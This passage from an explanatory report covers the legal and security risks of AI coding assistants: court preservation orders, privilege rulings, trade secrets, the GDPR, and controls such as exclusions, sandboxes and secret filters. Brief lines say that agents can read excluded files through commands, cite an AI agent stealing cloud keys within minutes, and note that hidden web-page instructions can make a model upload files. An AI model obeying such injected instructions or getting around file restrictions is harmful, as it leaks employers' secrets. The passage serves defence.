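These safeguards are weaker when the provider is in another country. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. China has a rule against unlawfully keeping inputs that can identify a user, but it covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a foreign customer can't count on it.

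If the insurer's agent had sent query results with customers' ages and medical conditions, a European authority could investigate what the provider did with them. It could do nothing about the pricing function in the same prompt, because the GDPR protects only information about people.

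## What legal risks does an employer take on?

No privacy regulator protects the pricing function, so the insurer has to rely on trade-secret law and its contracts. Either protection can fail because of how the insurer's staff handled the code. The insurer's prompts can also become evidence in a lawsuit, even one between other companies.

### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying millions of Times articles to train its models. Other publishers brought similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan is hearing the cases together. The publishers want to show that ChatGPT repeats their articles, and much of the evidence is in users' conversations.

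In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep every conversation, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI had not told her that it would. Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, then ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order took effect on 13 May and applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

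OpenAI (2025) wrote to Judge Wang the next day that her order was forcing it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to businesses, governments and individuals. Within two days, Wang denied this first request to reconsider. On 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it reasonable to infer that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

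Some customers who paid for a business product, such as small companies on the ChatGPT Team plan, lost 30-day deletion just as free users did. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the affected accounts as ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with API customers who had no zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and ZDR traffic on the API were exempt.

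The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named. In October 2025 OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data. OpenAI may still have a chat that the insurer's developer deleted in June 2025.

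OpenAI's retention policy already allowed for this. The company promises to delete data within 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain" it, and most such promises have a similar exception. The insurer had no dispute with The New York Times and took no part in the hearings, but the order could still prevent the deletion it had relied on.

Zero data retention (ZDR) protected customers' data here because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve, but it might not always do so. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to start keeping records of visitors' requests that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory. A court could in principle issue a similar order to an AI provider.

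### Twenty million conversations in evidence

The publishers wanted to read some of the chats as well as have them preserved. They asked for 120 million conversations and accepted a random sample of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that concerned the publishers. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He also rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade its users' privacy.

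Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample left out Enterprise, Edu, Business (the renamed Team plan) and API customers. An employer's exposure therefore comes from staff who used personal accounts. If the pool held ten billion conversations, which fits the "many, many billions" mentioned in court, any one chat had only a 1 in 500 chance of being picked. But an employer whose staff had held 5,000 work chats on personal accounts would expect about ten in the sample. The publishers' lawyers and experts could read any pricing formula in those ten, though a court's protective order restricts what they may do with it.

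Heavier redaction would hide more, but it can make the evidence useless. When OpenAI first delivered the sample in December 2025, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called the data unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before OpenAI had a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Microsoft, also a defendant, agreed to share 8.1 million Copilot logs, according to Belanger's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (2026). These apparently came from Microsoft's general chatbot, not GitHub's coding assistant.

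In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions against OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that it kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and that it had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample because the originals were gone. If they are right, some users got the deletion they had been promised because OpenAI disobeyed the order, and an employer can't rely on that happening.

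The News Plaintiffs also say that OpenAI already held a separate collection of 78 million de-identified conversations when it was telling the court how costly it would be to prepare a sample of 20 million. OpenAI has replied that the collection consisted of copies of data the sample already represented. The existence of another large set of copies is worrying for customers, whoever wins the argument about disclosure.

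OpenAI opposed the sanctions in August and called the disputed conduct routine, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). By October it was defending itself with the sample of 20 million chats, in which its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because they think the deletions skewed it. As of 2 November, the court had not decided whether the training was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

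### Are AI chats privileged?

The insurer is more likely to have to produce prompts in a case of its own. Suppose customers sue, claiming that the surcharge for people over 75 is discriminatory. Their lawyers can ask for records of how the company built it, including coding sessions. If the insurer has copies, either on the developer's laptop or in the cloud storage it set up to satisfy Anthropic's monitoring rule, the lawyers don't need to approach the provider. Once the insurer expects a lawsuit, it must generally stop deleting anything relevant, including those sessions.

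Most coding prompts, like emails between two developers, have no special protection. Prompts that ask for legal help, such as "Does this surcharge break age discrimination law?", are a harder case because two American doctrines might apply. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation.

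Neither helped Bradley Heppner, the defendant in a federal fraud case. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, he used Claude on his own initiative to analyse his legal position, and later gave the resulting documents to his lawyers. The FBI found about 31 of them when it searched his home, according to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026). In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read the documents.

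Judge Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer, and that Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect prompts, train on them and disclose them to others, including the government. The work product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to prepare the documents. But Rakoff said an assistant used at a lawyer's direction might count as the lawyer's agent, as Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* notes.

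A federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, on the same day in February 2026 that Rakoff announced his decision from the bench. The plaintiff, who was suing without a lawyer, had used ChatGPT to prepare the case. The court treated the material as work product and held that the plaintiff did not give up that protection by typing it into ChatGPT, because ChatGPT is a tool and not an opponent in the lawsuit. In 2024 a California court had already protected prompts that lawyers wrote while investigating a copyright claim against OpenAI.

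The rulings conflict less than they appear to. People without lawyers have to prepare their own cases, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Work-product protection also survives most disclosures that don't help the opponent, while attorney-client privilege is usually lost once an outsider sees the communication. But the judges do disagree about whether a chatbot counts as an outsider, and none of these decisions binds other courts. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call Rakoff's ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, arguing that a chatbot differs from a word processor because its user is conversing with something.

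The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that Rakoff did not decide whether a non-public tool or a stricter privacy policy would change the result. A business account would address his point about confidentiality fairly well, but the assistant still wouldn't be a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that his reasoning also applies to some enterprise services. The insurer's developer should take the question about age discrimination to the legal department.

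### What makes code a trade secret

A trade secret needs no registration. The owner has to prove in court that the information qualifies, usually after something has gone wrong. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, it qualifies if:

- the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and
- it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

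The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, sets much the same test, in three parts. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps, in the circumstances, to keep it secret.

The insurer's pricing function should be valuable enough to qualify as a trade secret, since a rival that knew the formula could undercut it for the insurer's most desirable customers. Routine code, such as a script that renames files, would not qualify however well the insurer protected it. Disputes over AI assistants will mostly be about whether the employer took reasonable measures to keep its code secret.

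Courts have published very few decisions, if any, from 2025 or 2026 on whether code loses trade secret protection when an employer sends it to an AI service, so lawyers have to argue from older cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. In 2017 a federal court in New York refused an injunction to Broker Genius, a maker of event-ticket pricing software, because the company had shown customers how its program worked without binding them to confidentiality.

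### Code in a personal account

In the first case, the developer pastes the pricing function into a personal account with training switched on. The account's terms let the provider use the code for its own purposes, which is close to the disclosure described in *Monsanto*. A rival's lawyer could also use the reasoning in *Heppner* to argue that nobody can expect secrecy under a consumer privacy policy.

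The insurer can reasonably reply that an employee disclosed the function without permission, and that the law requires reasonable measures rather than perfect ones. The function also remains unknown to competitors as long as it is stored only on a provider's servers.

The outcome would probably depend on what the insurer had done beforehand. If it had forbidden personal accounts, blocked them on work machines and supplied an approved alternative, it shouldn't lose the secret because of one developer's lapse. Having the developer delete the session as soon as anyone noticed would also help. If managers knew that half the team used personal subscriptions and said nothing, the insurer would struggle to show that it had taken any meaningful measures. Samsung's ban of May 2023, with its threat of dismissal, would look good in such a case, and better than its decision two months earlier to lift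 a block and send round a notice.

Even if the surcharge rule is still legally a trade secret, the insurer may find it hard to enforce its rights. Suppose a rival's developer gets the rule from a model's answer and uses it. Under the US act, the rival is generally liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained or disclosed the secret wrongfully. A developer who asked for a premium calculation and received one has no such reason. The insurer could notify the rival in writing, but it would first have to discover the use, and it would have to prove that the rule came from its code. The insurer could most easily sue its own developer, who is least able to pay damages.

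Copyright might help a little, because it protects code whether or not the code is secret. But it covers only how the program is written, so a rival could apply the same pricing method in different code without infringing.

### Code under a business contract

Companies have long shared trade secrets with suppliers, such as designs with factories and source code with cloud hosts, and courts accept this as long as the supplier has a duty of confidentiality. Code that the insurer sends under a business contract containing such a duty should therefore keep its trade secret protection. Privilege is much easier to lose by sharing than trade secret protection is.

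The duty of confidentiality must last as long as the code is valuable and bind everyone who receives it. Some confidentiality clauses expire a few years after the contract ends, while a pricing method could stay valuable for twenty years. A clause may also exclude feedback, such as a conversation that a developer has rated. If the insurer uses a router that sends its code to the cheapest available host, that host may not owe the insurer any duty of confidentiality. A judge might reasonably question the insurer's decision to send its most valuable code to a company it couldn't identify.

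What counts as reasonable can change as companies learn of new risks. Before November 2026, few customers had reason to suspect that hosts were forwarding requests marked ZDR to MiniMax. A company that keeps sending secret code by the same route after reading OpenRouter's warning is in a weaker position than one that used that route in August.

Theft is less damaging to trade secret protection. An intruder who steals prompts from a host has used improper means, and the code remains a trade secret if the thief doesn't spread it widely. Once the code is on a public website, an injunction against the thief won't restore its secrecy.

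### Promises to clients

Sometimes the code belongs to someone other than the employer. Suppose an insurer hires a software consultancy to maintain its pricing system, and the contract lets the consultancy show the code only to its own employees and to subcontractors the insurer has approved. If a consultant opens the project with a coding assistant, the consultancy has probably broken the contract as soon as the assistant sends any code to its provider, even if the provider deletes it immediately and nobody sees it.

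The consultancy might answer that an assistant is a tool like email or cloud storage, which the client never objected to. That argument could work if the clause is loosely worded, and many contracts signed before 2023 didn't anticipate the question. But it is hard to make if the clause names approved subcontractors and the AI company isn't one of them, and harder still for the other companies that host its models.

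The insurer may also expose another company's confidential code without noticing. Its repository may contain an actuarial library licensed from another company, whose source code the insurer has agreed to keep confidential. An agent searching for "premium" will open that library as readily as the insurer's own files.

Many of these agreements also require the recipient to destroy the material when the work ends and certify that it has done so. The consultancy can wipe its laptops, but it can't certify the destruction of a session that Anthropic may keep for five years because a consultant left the training setting on. The OpenAI order created the same difficulty. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) points out that employees who used personal ChatGPT accounts for work may have unknowingly put their employers' information under a legal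 hold. That information could just as easily have been a client's.

An employer may also owe a client more than it can recover from its AI provider. Clients often insist on a high liability cap for breaches of confidentiality, or no cap at all. If a consultancy's client, an insurer, claims $5 million, but the provider's liability to the consultancy is capped at a year's fees of $96,000, the consultancy has to cover the rest.

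### Personal data in code and test files

Source code usually contains some personal data, at least the names and email addresses of programmers in the project's history. Test files can contain far more. For example, a developer might copy the records of 500 real customers into a test database because invented records don't trigger a bug.

Under the GDPR, the insurer is the controller because it decides why and how to use the personal data. Its AI provider is normally a processor. The insurer must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, have a written contract with it that meets the law's requirements, and have some say over subprocessors. If the provider trains on the data for its own benefit, it becomes a controller for that use, and the insurer needs a separate legal justification for handing the data over. The insurer would struggle to find one for data about medical conditions,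 which the GDPR protects more strictly.

Even with a good contract, an employer must still ask whether the data should be in the prompt. The GDPR limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. A developer fixing a crash that affects older customers, for example, needs an age and a policy type, but seldom a name or a diagnosis.

The insurer has no processor contract when an employee uses a personal account. If the employee sent query results about real customers through that account, the insurer would probably have to treat this as a personal data breach. It would then have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, it would also have to tell the customers. The insurer may learn of the breach late if the employee doesn't report it.

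Sending the data to a provider outside the European Economic Area adds another set of rules. The transfer is simplest under an adequacy decision, the European Commission's finding that a country protects personal data well enough. For the United States, the decision covers only companies that have joined a certification scheme called the Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025, but the EU's highest court had struck down two earlier arrangements, the second in 2020 because of American surveillance powers. Where no adequacy decision applies, companies mostly use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, and must check whether the other country's laws would stop the recipient from honouring them.

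In May 2025 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could view European users' data and the company hadn't shown that the data was as well protected there as in Europe. The data was mainly stored outside China, but viewing it remotely from there still counted as a transfer. If an American host sent a European insurer's prompts on to MiniMax, the insurer would have transferred data to China without planning or assessing the transfer.

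American court orders can also conflict with these duties. When a contract ends, the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data unless EU or member state law requires it to keep a copy. An order from a court in Manhattan doesn't qualify for that exception. For over four months in 2025, European customers on the affected plans had a processor that might be unable to delete their data on instruction. The later exemption for European conversations removed most of the problem.

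### When a government can demand the data

Every provider is subject to some government that can demand data. How hard such a demand is to make, whether the customer finds out, and what anyone can do about it all vary.

In the United States, investigators generally need a warrant to get the contents of stored communications from a provider. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider within American jurisdiction has to hand over data it controls even if it is stored in another country. A European insurer that pays extra to store its prompts in Frankfurt gets faster answers and some help with data transfer rules, but an American provider could still receive a warrant for those prompts. The provider can contest the demand in court. It can often tell the customer about the demand, though a judge may temporarily forbid this.

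China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies seek data. A Chinese company is much less able to refuse a request, and customers abroad are unlikely to hear of one. The 2021 law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the insurer sued a Chinese provider over a stolen pricing method in the insurer's own country, it might be unable to get the provider's logs.

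Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also restricted American companies' contracts with suppliers linked to China and a few other countries if those contracts give the suppliers access to bulk sensitive data about Americans. Health data counts as bulk when it covers more than 10,000 people within a year. A coding agent that debugs against a live health claims database could exceed that number in one large query.

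Whether these rules apply depends much more on which company handles the prompt than on where the model was developed. An American host can run a DeepSeek model on its own machines without giving any Chinese company the prompts. The customer relies on the host to keep the prompts on those machines, which the three hosts that passed requests on to MiniMax did not do.

Zero data retention (ZDR) reduces the past data a government can collect, but it protects less against an order to copy future prompts. An employer also has to judge whether any government would want its code. An intelligence service is unlikely to target a formula for pricing household insurance, but Samsung's software for measuring chip yields is the kind of thing governments have tried hard to obtain.

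## Which contracts, settings and filters reduce the risk?

Most of the leaks so far had ordinary causes, such as a password in a configuration file or a supplier nobody had checked. An employer can address those causes and still use a remote service, though it can't do much about foreign intelligence laws.

### Contract clauses

A small customer usually has to accept or reject an AI provider's standard contract as written, while a large one can negotiate. Both should check how the contract defines the data it protects. A no-training clause should cover de-identified data too, because that can still include the insurer's pricing function. Some confidentiality clauses protect only material marked "confidential", a label users rarely write on prompts, so the clause should name prompts and answers as protected.

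The GDPR requires a processor to tell its customer before it adds a subprocessor for personal data. The processor typically updates a web page and emails anyone who subscribed to it, and a customer who objects can cancel. This works only if the processor discloses the change, which the hosts that forwarded prompts to MiniMax apparently hadn't done.

A deletion clause should cover copies made for testing and analytics, since thieves took copies of that kind from Together and Fireworks. Providers usually meet audit rights by handing over a SOC 2 report, so these rights are weaker than they sound. A European insurer can ask for more, because DORA, an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have inspection rights in contracts for technology that supports critical functions.

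A contract can also require prompt notice of a breach, but the notice period normally starts when the provider discovers the breach, and none of the three hosts in the Dragos study had done so.

### Using the employer's own cloud account

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to language models through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. An employer that already keeps its databases with one of them can connect a tool such as Claude Code to its account there. The employer can then reuse its existing contract and access rules, and often choose the region where the model runs. With Bedrock, it also avoids having Anthropic handle its prompts.

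The company that bills for a model may not be the one that runs it. When Claude became available in Microsoft Foundry in November 2025, it ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handled access and billing.

Even when an employer uses its own API key, the toolmaker may still handle the code, as Cursor does. GitHub (2026) extended bring-your-own-key to Copilot Business and Enterprise in the spring, but an employer should check which features use the key, since a tool may still send inline suggestions or indexing through its own servers.

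A cloud account adds risks such as LLMjacking, in which a thief uses stolen credentials to run models at the employer's expense. If an administrator switches on prompt logging, the employer gains a useful record for investigations but also has another store of source code to protect.

### Encryption keys held by the customer

With customer-held keys, the provider encrypts stored prompts with a data key, and the customer's key service encrypts that data key with a master key. To read the prompts again, the provider has to ask the service to decrypt the data key. The customer can log each request, and can disable the master key to make everything stored under it unreadable. Disabling the key is particularly useful at the end of a contract, because it also covers backups the provider might forget to delete.

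An encryption key can't hide a prompt from the model, because the model calculates with the words themselves and properly encrypted text looks like random numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, put them at 10,000 to 100,000 times slower for all but small models. At that rate, an answer that normally takes ten seconds would take between about 28 hours and 12 days.

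The provider has to decrypt the prompt, and an intruder who can see incoming requests can copy it at that point. An intruder who controls the provider's storage software may be able to request the key as the provider does. Copies that an engineer has moved elsewhere, like Together's test samples, may not be encrypted with the customer's key.

### Excluded files, and agents that read them anyway

An exclusion list names files that the tool should not send. The provider can't store, read, train on or lose a file it never receives. However, exclusions work better for completion and chat than for agents.

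Administrators on Copilot Business and Enterprise plans can set content exclusions centrally. In April 2026, these had no effect on the command-line tool, the cloud coding agent or agent mode in editors, according to GitHub's *Configuring content exclusion for your repository*. They have worked in the command-line tool and the Copilot app since 2 September, according to GitHub's *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026). Agent mode in VS Code and other editors still didn't support them in August, and the September announcement doesn't mention it. An employer can test whether exclusions work in agent mode by putting a nonsense word in an excluded file and asking the agent what the word is.

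Exclusions have smaller gaps too. GitHub warns that the editor may pass on type information from an excluded file, and that exclusions don't cover symbolic links (shortcuts that point to another file) or repositories on remote file systems.

Cursor skips .env files by default, and developers can list others in a file called .cursorignore. Its agent can't open ignored files directly, but terminal commands and MCP tools, which connect the agent to other software, may still read them, according to Cursor's *Ignore files*. On Cursor's forum, ManfredKellermann asked in *Excluding files from AI* whether this meant listed files weren't guaranteed to stay off the AI servers, which he said would be a deal-breaker for his company. The reply confirmed that they weren't. A bug report on a version from February 2026, *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, describes terminal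 commands that were blocked on some attempts and not on others.

Claude Code restricts file access with "deny" rules. According to Anthropic, a rule against reading .env covers the tool's own file reader and familiar commands such as "cat", but not a search of the whole folder or a script that opens the file itself. Writing "never read .env" in CLAUDE.md influences what the model tries to do but doesn't block access to the file.

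Claude Code has a sandbox that uses the operating system to limit what a command, and any program it starts, can reach. It is off by default, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the sandbox doesn't govern Claude's built-in file reader, so an employer also needs deny rules. Users can't override a deny rule set by an administrator, but they can widen the sandbox's read access. Commands that can't run in the sandbox go through the usual permission process instead. Anthropic also offers a setting that makes Claude Code fail if the sandbox is unavailable.

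A team that uses several tools has to maintain several lists of excluded files. Gemini Code Assist reads .aiexclude or .gitignore, while Gemini's command-line tool reads .geminiignore, according to Google's *Exclude files from Gemini Code Assist use*. JetBrains's agent, Junie, asks the developer for approval before it opens an ignored file (JetBrains, 2025), so a developer in a hurry can grant access by mistake.

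If the sandbox successfully hides the configuration file, the insurer's tests can't connect to the database, so they fail and the agent can't check its fix. It is better to give the agent a different configuration file, with the password for a test database that contains only invented customer records.

### Filters that look for secrets

A secrets filter scans each prompt before it reaches the AI provider and blocks or masks anything that looks like a credential. Most filters search for known formats, such as the fixed opening letters of an AWS key, and many also flag long strings that look random. The filter can run on the laptop or on the company's proxy. McDaniel, whose employer sells a laptop filter, argues for running it on the laptop because the customer controls only the first step in sending a prompt.

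Filters miss many secrets, and trivial details can determine which ones. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, placed generated credentials in different surroundings and ran three scanners on them, one of them her own. Hers found at least 99.8% in ten kinds of surroundings but only 52% when the credential ended in a hyphen, because some of its rules expected a letter or digit there. Few real keys end that way, and she calculated that the fault would affect one key in 64 for one common format. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, recognised most types of key only when a character from a fixed list came next. Mishra compared all three scanners on only ten types of credential and found no statistically significant difference in how many they caught.

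*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 real credentials in live web applications. The best overall, SecretSifter, found 151 of them (77.8%) and raised about 24 false alarms, so 86.3% of its alerts were correct. Titus found only 20.6% of the credentials, and SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms. The rates may differ for prompts, because web pages contain a lot of compressed code, which is hard to scan.

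Agyemang and colleagues tested filters on 1,300 synthetic prompts. A filter based on patterns alone caught every AWS key but missed every password, since a password can be any string. Adding a program that recognises names helped, but 16% of the items marked sensitive in the configuration prompts and 43% of those in the code prompts still passed through the filter unchanged. The researchers generated the prompts from a few dozen templates, so these rates are only a rough guide.

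Developers who see too many false alarms will turn the filter off. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real coding chats for secrets and flagged 1,380 conversations. Many of the "secrets" were placeholders that the AI had written for the user to fill in, but some were real keys.

A language model can help tell the two apart. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) cites a detector that combined patterns with a language model and scored about 0.985 on source code, on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. SecretSifter scored 0.818 on its harder test. The checking model has to run on the employer's own machines, or the filter will send the secret to another company.

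Chat filters weren't built for agents. Redaction tools typically check each request separately, as *PlanTwin* (2026) notes, so they don't track how much an agent has revealed across many requests. A pricing formula also has no standard format for them to detect.

### Marking documents in advance

A filter can recognise a confidential document that has no distinctive format if somebody has marked it beforehand. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) describes hiding a code in the text that a filter can detect before the text reaches the model. Unlike Dragos's canary tokens, the code works without a thief having to use it.

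The system calculates the 128-bit code from the file's identifier and a secret key. It hides the code in existing documents by swapping ordinary spaces for lookalikes, inserting invisible characters between letters, and replacing some Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. It can also use GPT-2, an older language model, to generate a fake document in which the choice of words carries the code.

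The researchers tested 100 texts per method. After copying, pasting and routine clean-up, the filter recovered the code from all the marked documents and 99% of the fakes. When the researchers deliberately stripped out unusual characters, recovery fell to zero for the marked documents but was still 97% for the fakes. Paraphrasing by a language model defeated both methods. The filter raised no false alarms in 800 checks of unmarked text, and checking for the hidden characters took less than a millisecond.

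In another test, ransomware used a language model to choose which files to hold for ransom. Two of the 288 files were marked, and the filter stopped each attack within two minutes, before it encrypted any files.

These results are for English prose, and source code is harder to mark. A Cyrillic letter in a function's name makes it a different name, and many programming languages reject the unusual spaces, so the marks would have to go in comments or documentation. Agents also often send excerpts, and a short one may not include all 72 spaces that the space-swapping method needs.

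An employer can run the filter on its own proxy, but the AI provider has to run it to catch code from a stolen file or a personal laptop. *Husn Canaries* (Hussein and Samy, 2026) proposes a version better suited to code, in which companies register distinctive patterns already in their repositories and providers check prompts against the register. Hussein and Samy built a working prototype with Claude Code but published no detection rates. The scheme depends on providers taking part, and the register would itself be sensitive.

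### Disguising the code

Another approach is to replace private names in a question before sending it. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code*, using a small agent that edited code locally and could ask a stronger cloud model for advice. A program swapped the names for placeholders and restored them in the reply. The average number of private names per question fell from 4.42 to 0.97, and the agent solved 25.0% of 500 software problems, compared with 24.6% without the placeholders.

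There was no apparent drawback, but the agent asked for advice in only 4.8% of its runs, so even useless answers would barely have changed the total.

The researchers also trained the agent to describe things by their role, such as "a user-scoped cache key", instead of by name. They trained it only on rewritten questions that revealed fewer names and still led to a successful repair. This agent solved 37.6% of the problems and revealed 1.20 names per question. Most of the improvement came from the training in general, since the agent solved 36.2% without any advice. When the researchers skipped the check that the repair still worked, the success rate with a different adviser fell from 40.6% to 22.4%, below the untrained agent's rate when working alone.

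Simply telling the untrained agent to protect private details made it ask for advice less often, but its questions revealed no less on average.

For the insurer, the main weakness of disguising code is that it hides the names but leaves the logic readable. Even if "rate_lookup" becomes "function_1", the prompt still shows a surcharge for customers over 75. *NOIR* (2026) goes further by running the first and last parts of an open-weight model on the customer's machine, so the cloud receives only the model's intermediate numbers. Agyemang and colleagues warn that such numbers can sometimes be turned back into text.

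### Accounts and credentials

An employer can connect approved accounts to its own login system, so that employees lose access on the day they leave. Some providers also let employers block personal accounts. The company's proxy adds a label to each request that names the organisation allowed to log in, and the provider refuses any other account. This works only if the proxy can decrypt the traffic, and it doesn't cover an employee's own laptop.

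Secrets need a different approach, because employers should assume that some will leak. Credentials should expire quickly, say after an hour. If every key in Together's June samples had expired that quickly, the thief who took the samples would have found nothing usable in them. Quick expiry gives less protection against faster attackers. McDaniel cites a case in which an AI agent went from scanning GitHub to taking data from a company's cloud key store in about five minutes. So each credential should also be as limited as possible, for example able to read only the test database and to work only from the company's network.

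After a key is exposed, the employer has to issue a replacement, switch its systems to the new key, cancel the old one and check the logs for anyone who used it. McDaniel advises replacing anything that may have been in a prompt, without waiting for proof of theft.

### The controls in a 50-person software firm

| Control | Storage | Reading by people | Training | Theft | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
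| Contract clauses | Limit it | Limit it | Forbid it | Little help | Undisclosed copies and suppliers |
| Employer's cloud account | May move the copy | Can involve fewer companies | Contract normally forbids it | Can leave fewer targets | Toolmaker may still see prompts |
| Customer-held keys | Copy remains, but locked | Customer can cut off access | Little help | Protect stored copies | Live requests |
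| File exclusions and sandbox | Prevent it for listed files | Same | Same | Same | Agents and test output |
| Secret filters | Prevent it for detected secrets | Same | Same | Same | Ordinary passwords and formulas |
| Marked documents | Prevent it if the filter blocks them | Same | Same | Same | Excerpts and paraphrases |
| Disguised code | Hides names | Hides names | Hides names | Hides names | Logic stays visible |
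| Approved accounts | Business terms apply | Business terms apply | Business terms apply | Little help | Personal devices |
| Short-lived credentials | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stolen secrets expire | Fast attackers; source code |

Suppose a software firm has 50 employees, 35 of whom write code. It has no security team, and one client's contract forbids the firm from sharing code with suppliers the client hasn't approved.

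Personal accounts are probably the firm's biggest problem and one of the cheapest to fix. It buys 35 business seats, connects them to the company login and blocks personal logins on work laptops. It also keeps the cautious client's project away from the assistant until the client approves the provider and its hosts in writing.

The firm then moves credentials out of project folders, gives agents a test database with passwords that expire after an hour, and turns on the sandbox and a secret filter. Suppose its agents would otherwise send 100 different secrets a month, 80 of them short-lived. A filter as good as SecretSifter would stop about 78, miss about 22 and raise about 12 false alarms. If it missed both kinds of secret at the same rate, four or five of the missed secrets would be long-lived keys. The firm wouldn't know which keys had leaked, so it should replace all its long-lived keys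 regularly as well as after a known leak.

The firm can leave customer-held encryption keys and disguised code for later. It has little chance of negotiating real audit rights. If its product already runs on Amazon's cloud, buying Claude through Bedrock gives it one fewer supplier to explain to clients. Otherwise, opening an Amazon account for this would only replace one supplier with another.

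## Can local models or protected hardware replace trust in the provider?

The 50-person firm's cautious client won't let it share code with unapproved suppliers. Filters and contracts don't solve this, because the code still goes to another company. If the firm runs an open-weight model in its own office, there is no supplier to approve. Confidential computing offers less, because a supplier still processes the code, though in protected memory that it shouldn't be able to read.

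### Running a model in the office

To run a model locally, a firm downloads the model's files and loads them into serving software on its own machine, which takes requests and returns the model's answers. Developers then connect their coding tool to that machine instead of a provider. DevTools Review's *Best AI Coding Tools for Privacy-Focused Developers (2026)* recommends Cline and Aider, two free agents that can work this way, though it relies on vendors' documentation and users' reports rather than its own testing. Cody Enterprise, which starts at $16,000 a year, is the only tool it tracks that is still on sale with a self-hosted option for whole teams. Tabnine, the older choice, no longer takes new customers.

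With a local model, nobody outside the firm stores the prompts, trains on them or forwards them. A court could still demand the firm's own records, but no government could get them from a provider. Taiwan's cabinet makes a similar distinction for its officials. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, its 2023 guidelines bar them from giving generative AI confidential information. The guidelines do allow closed models on government premises once the environment is confirmed secure, depending on how sensitive the information is.

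Some employers worry about models developed in China. A model's files can't send data anywhere by themselves if the firm uses a file format that can't contain program code, but an agent can send data because it runs commands the model writes. Hidden instructions in a web page might cause a model from any country to upload a file.

### What a local model leaves in place

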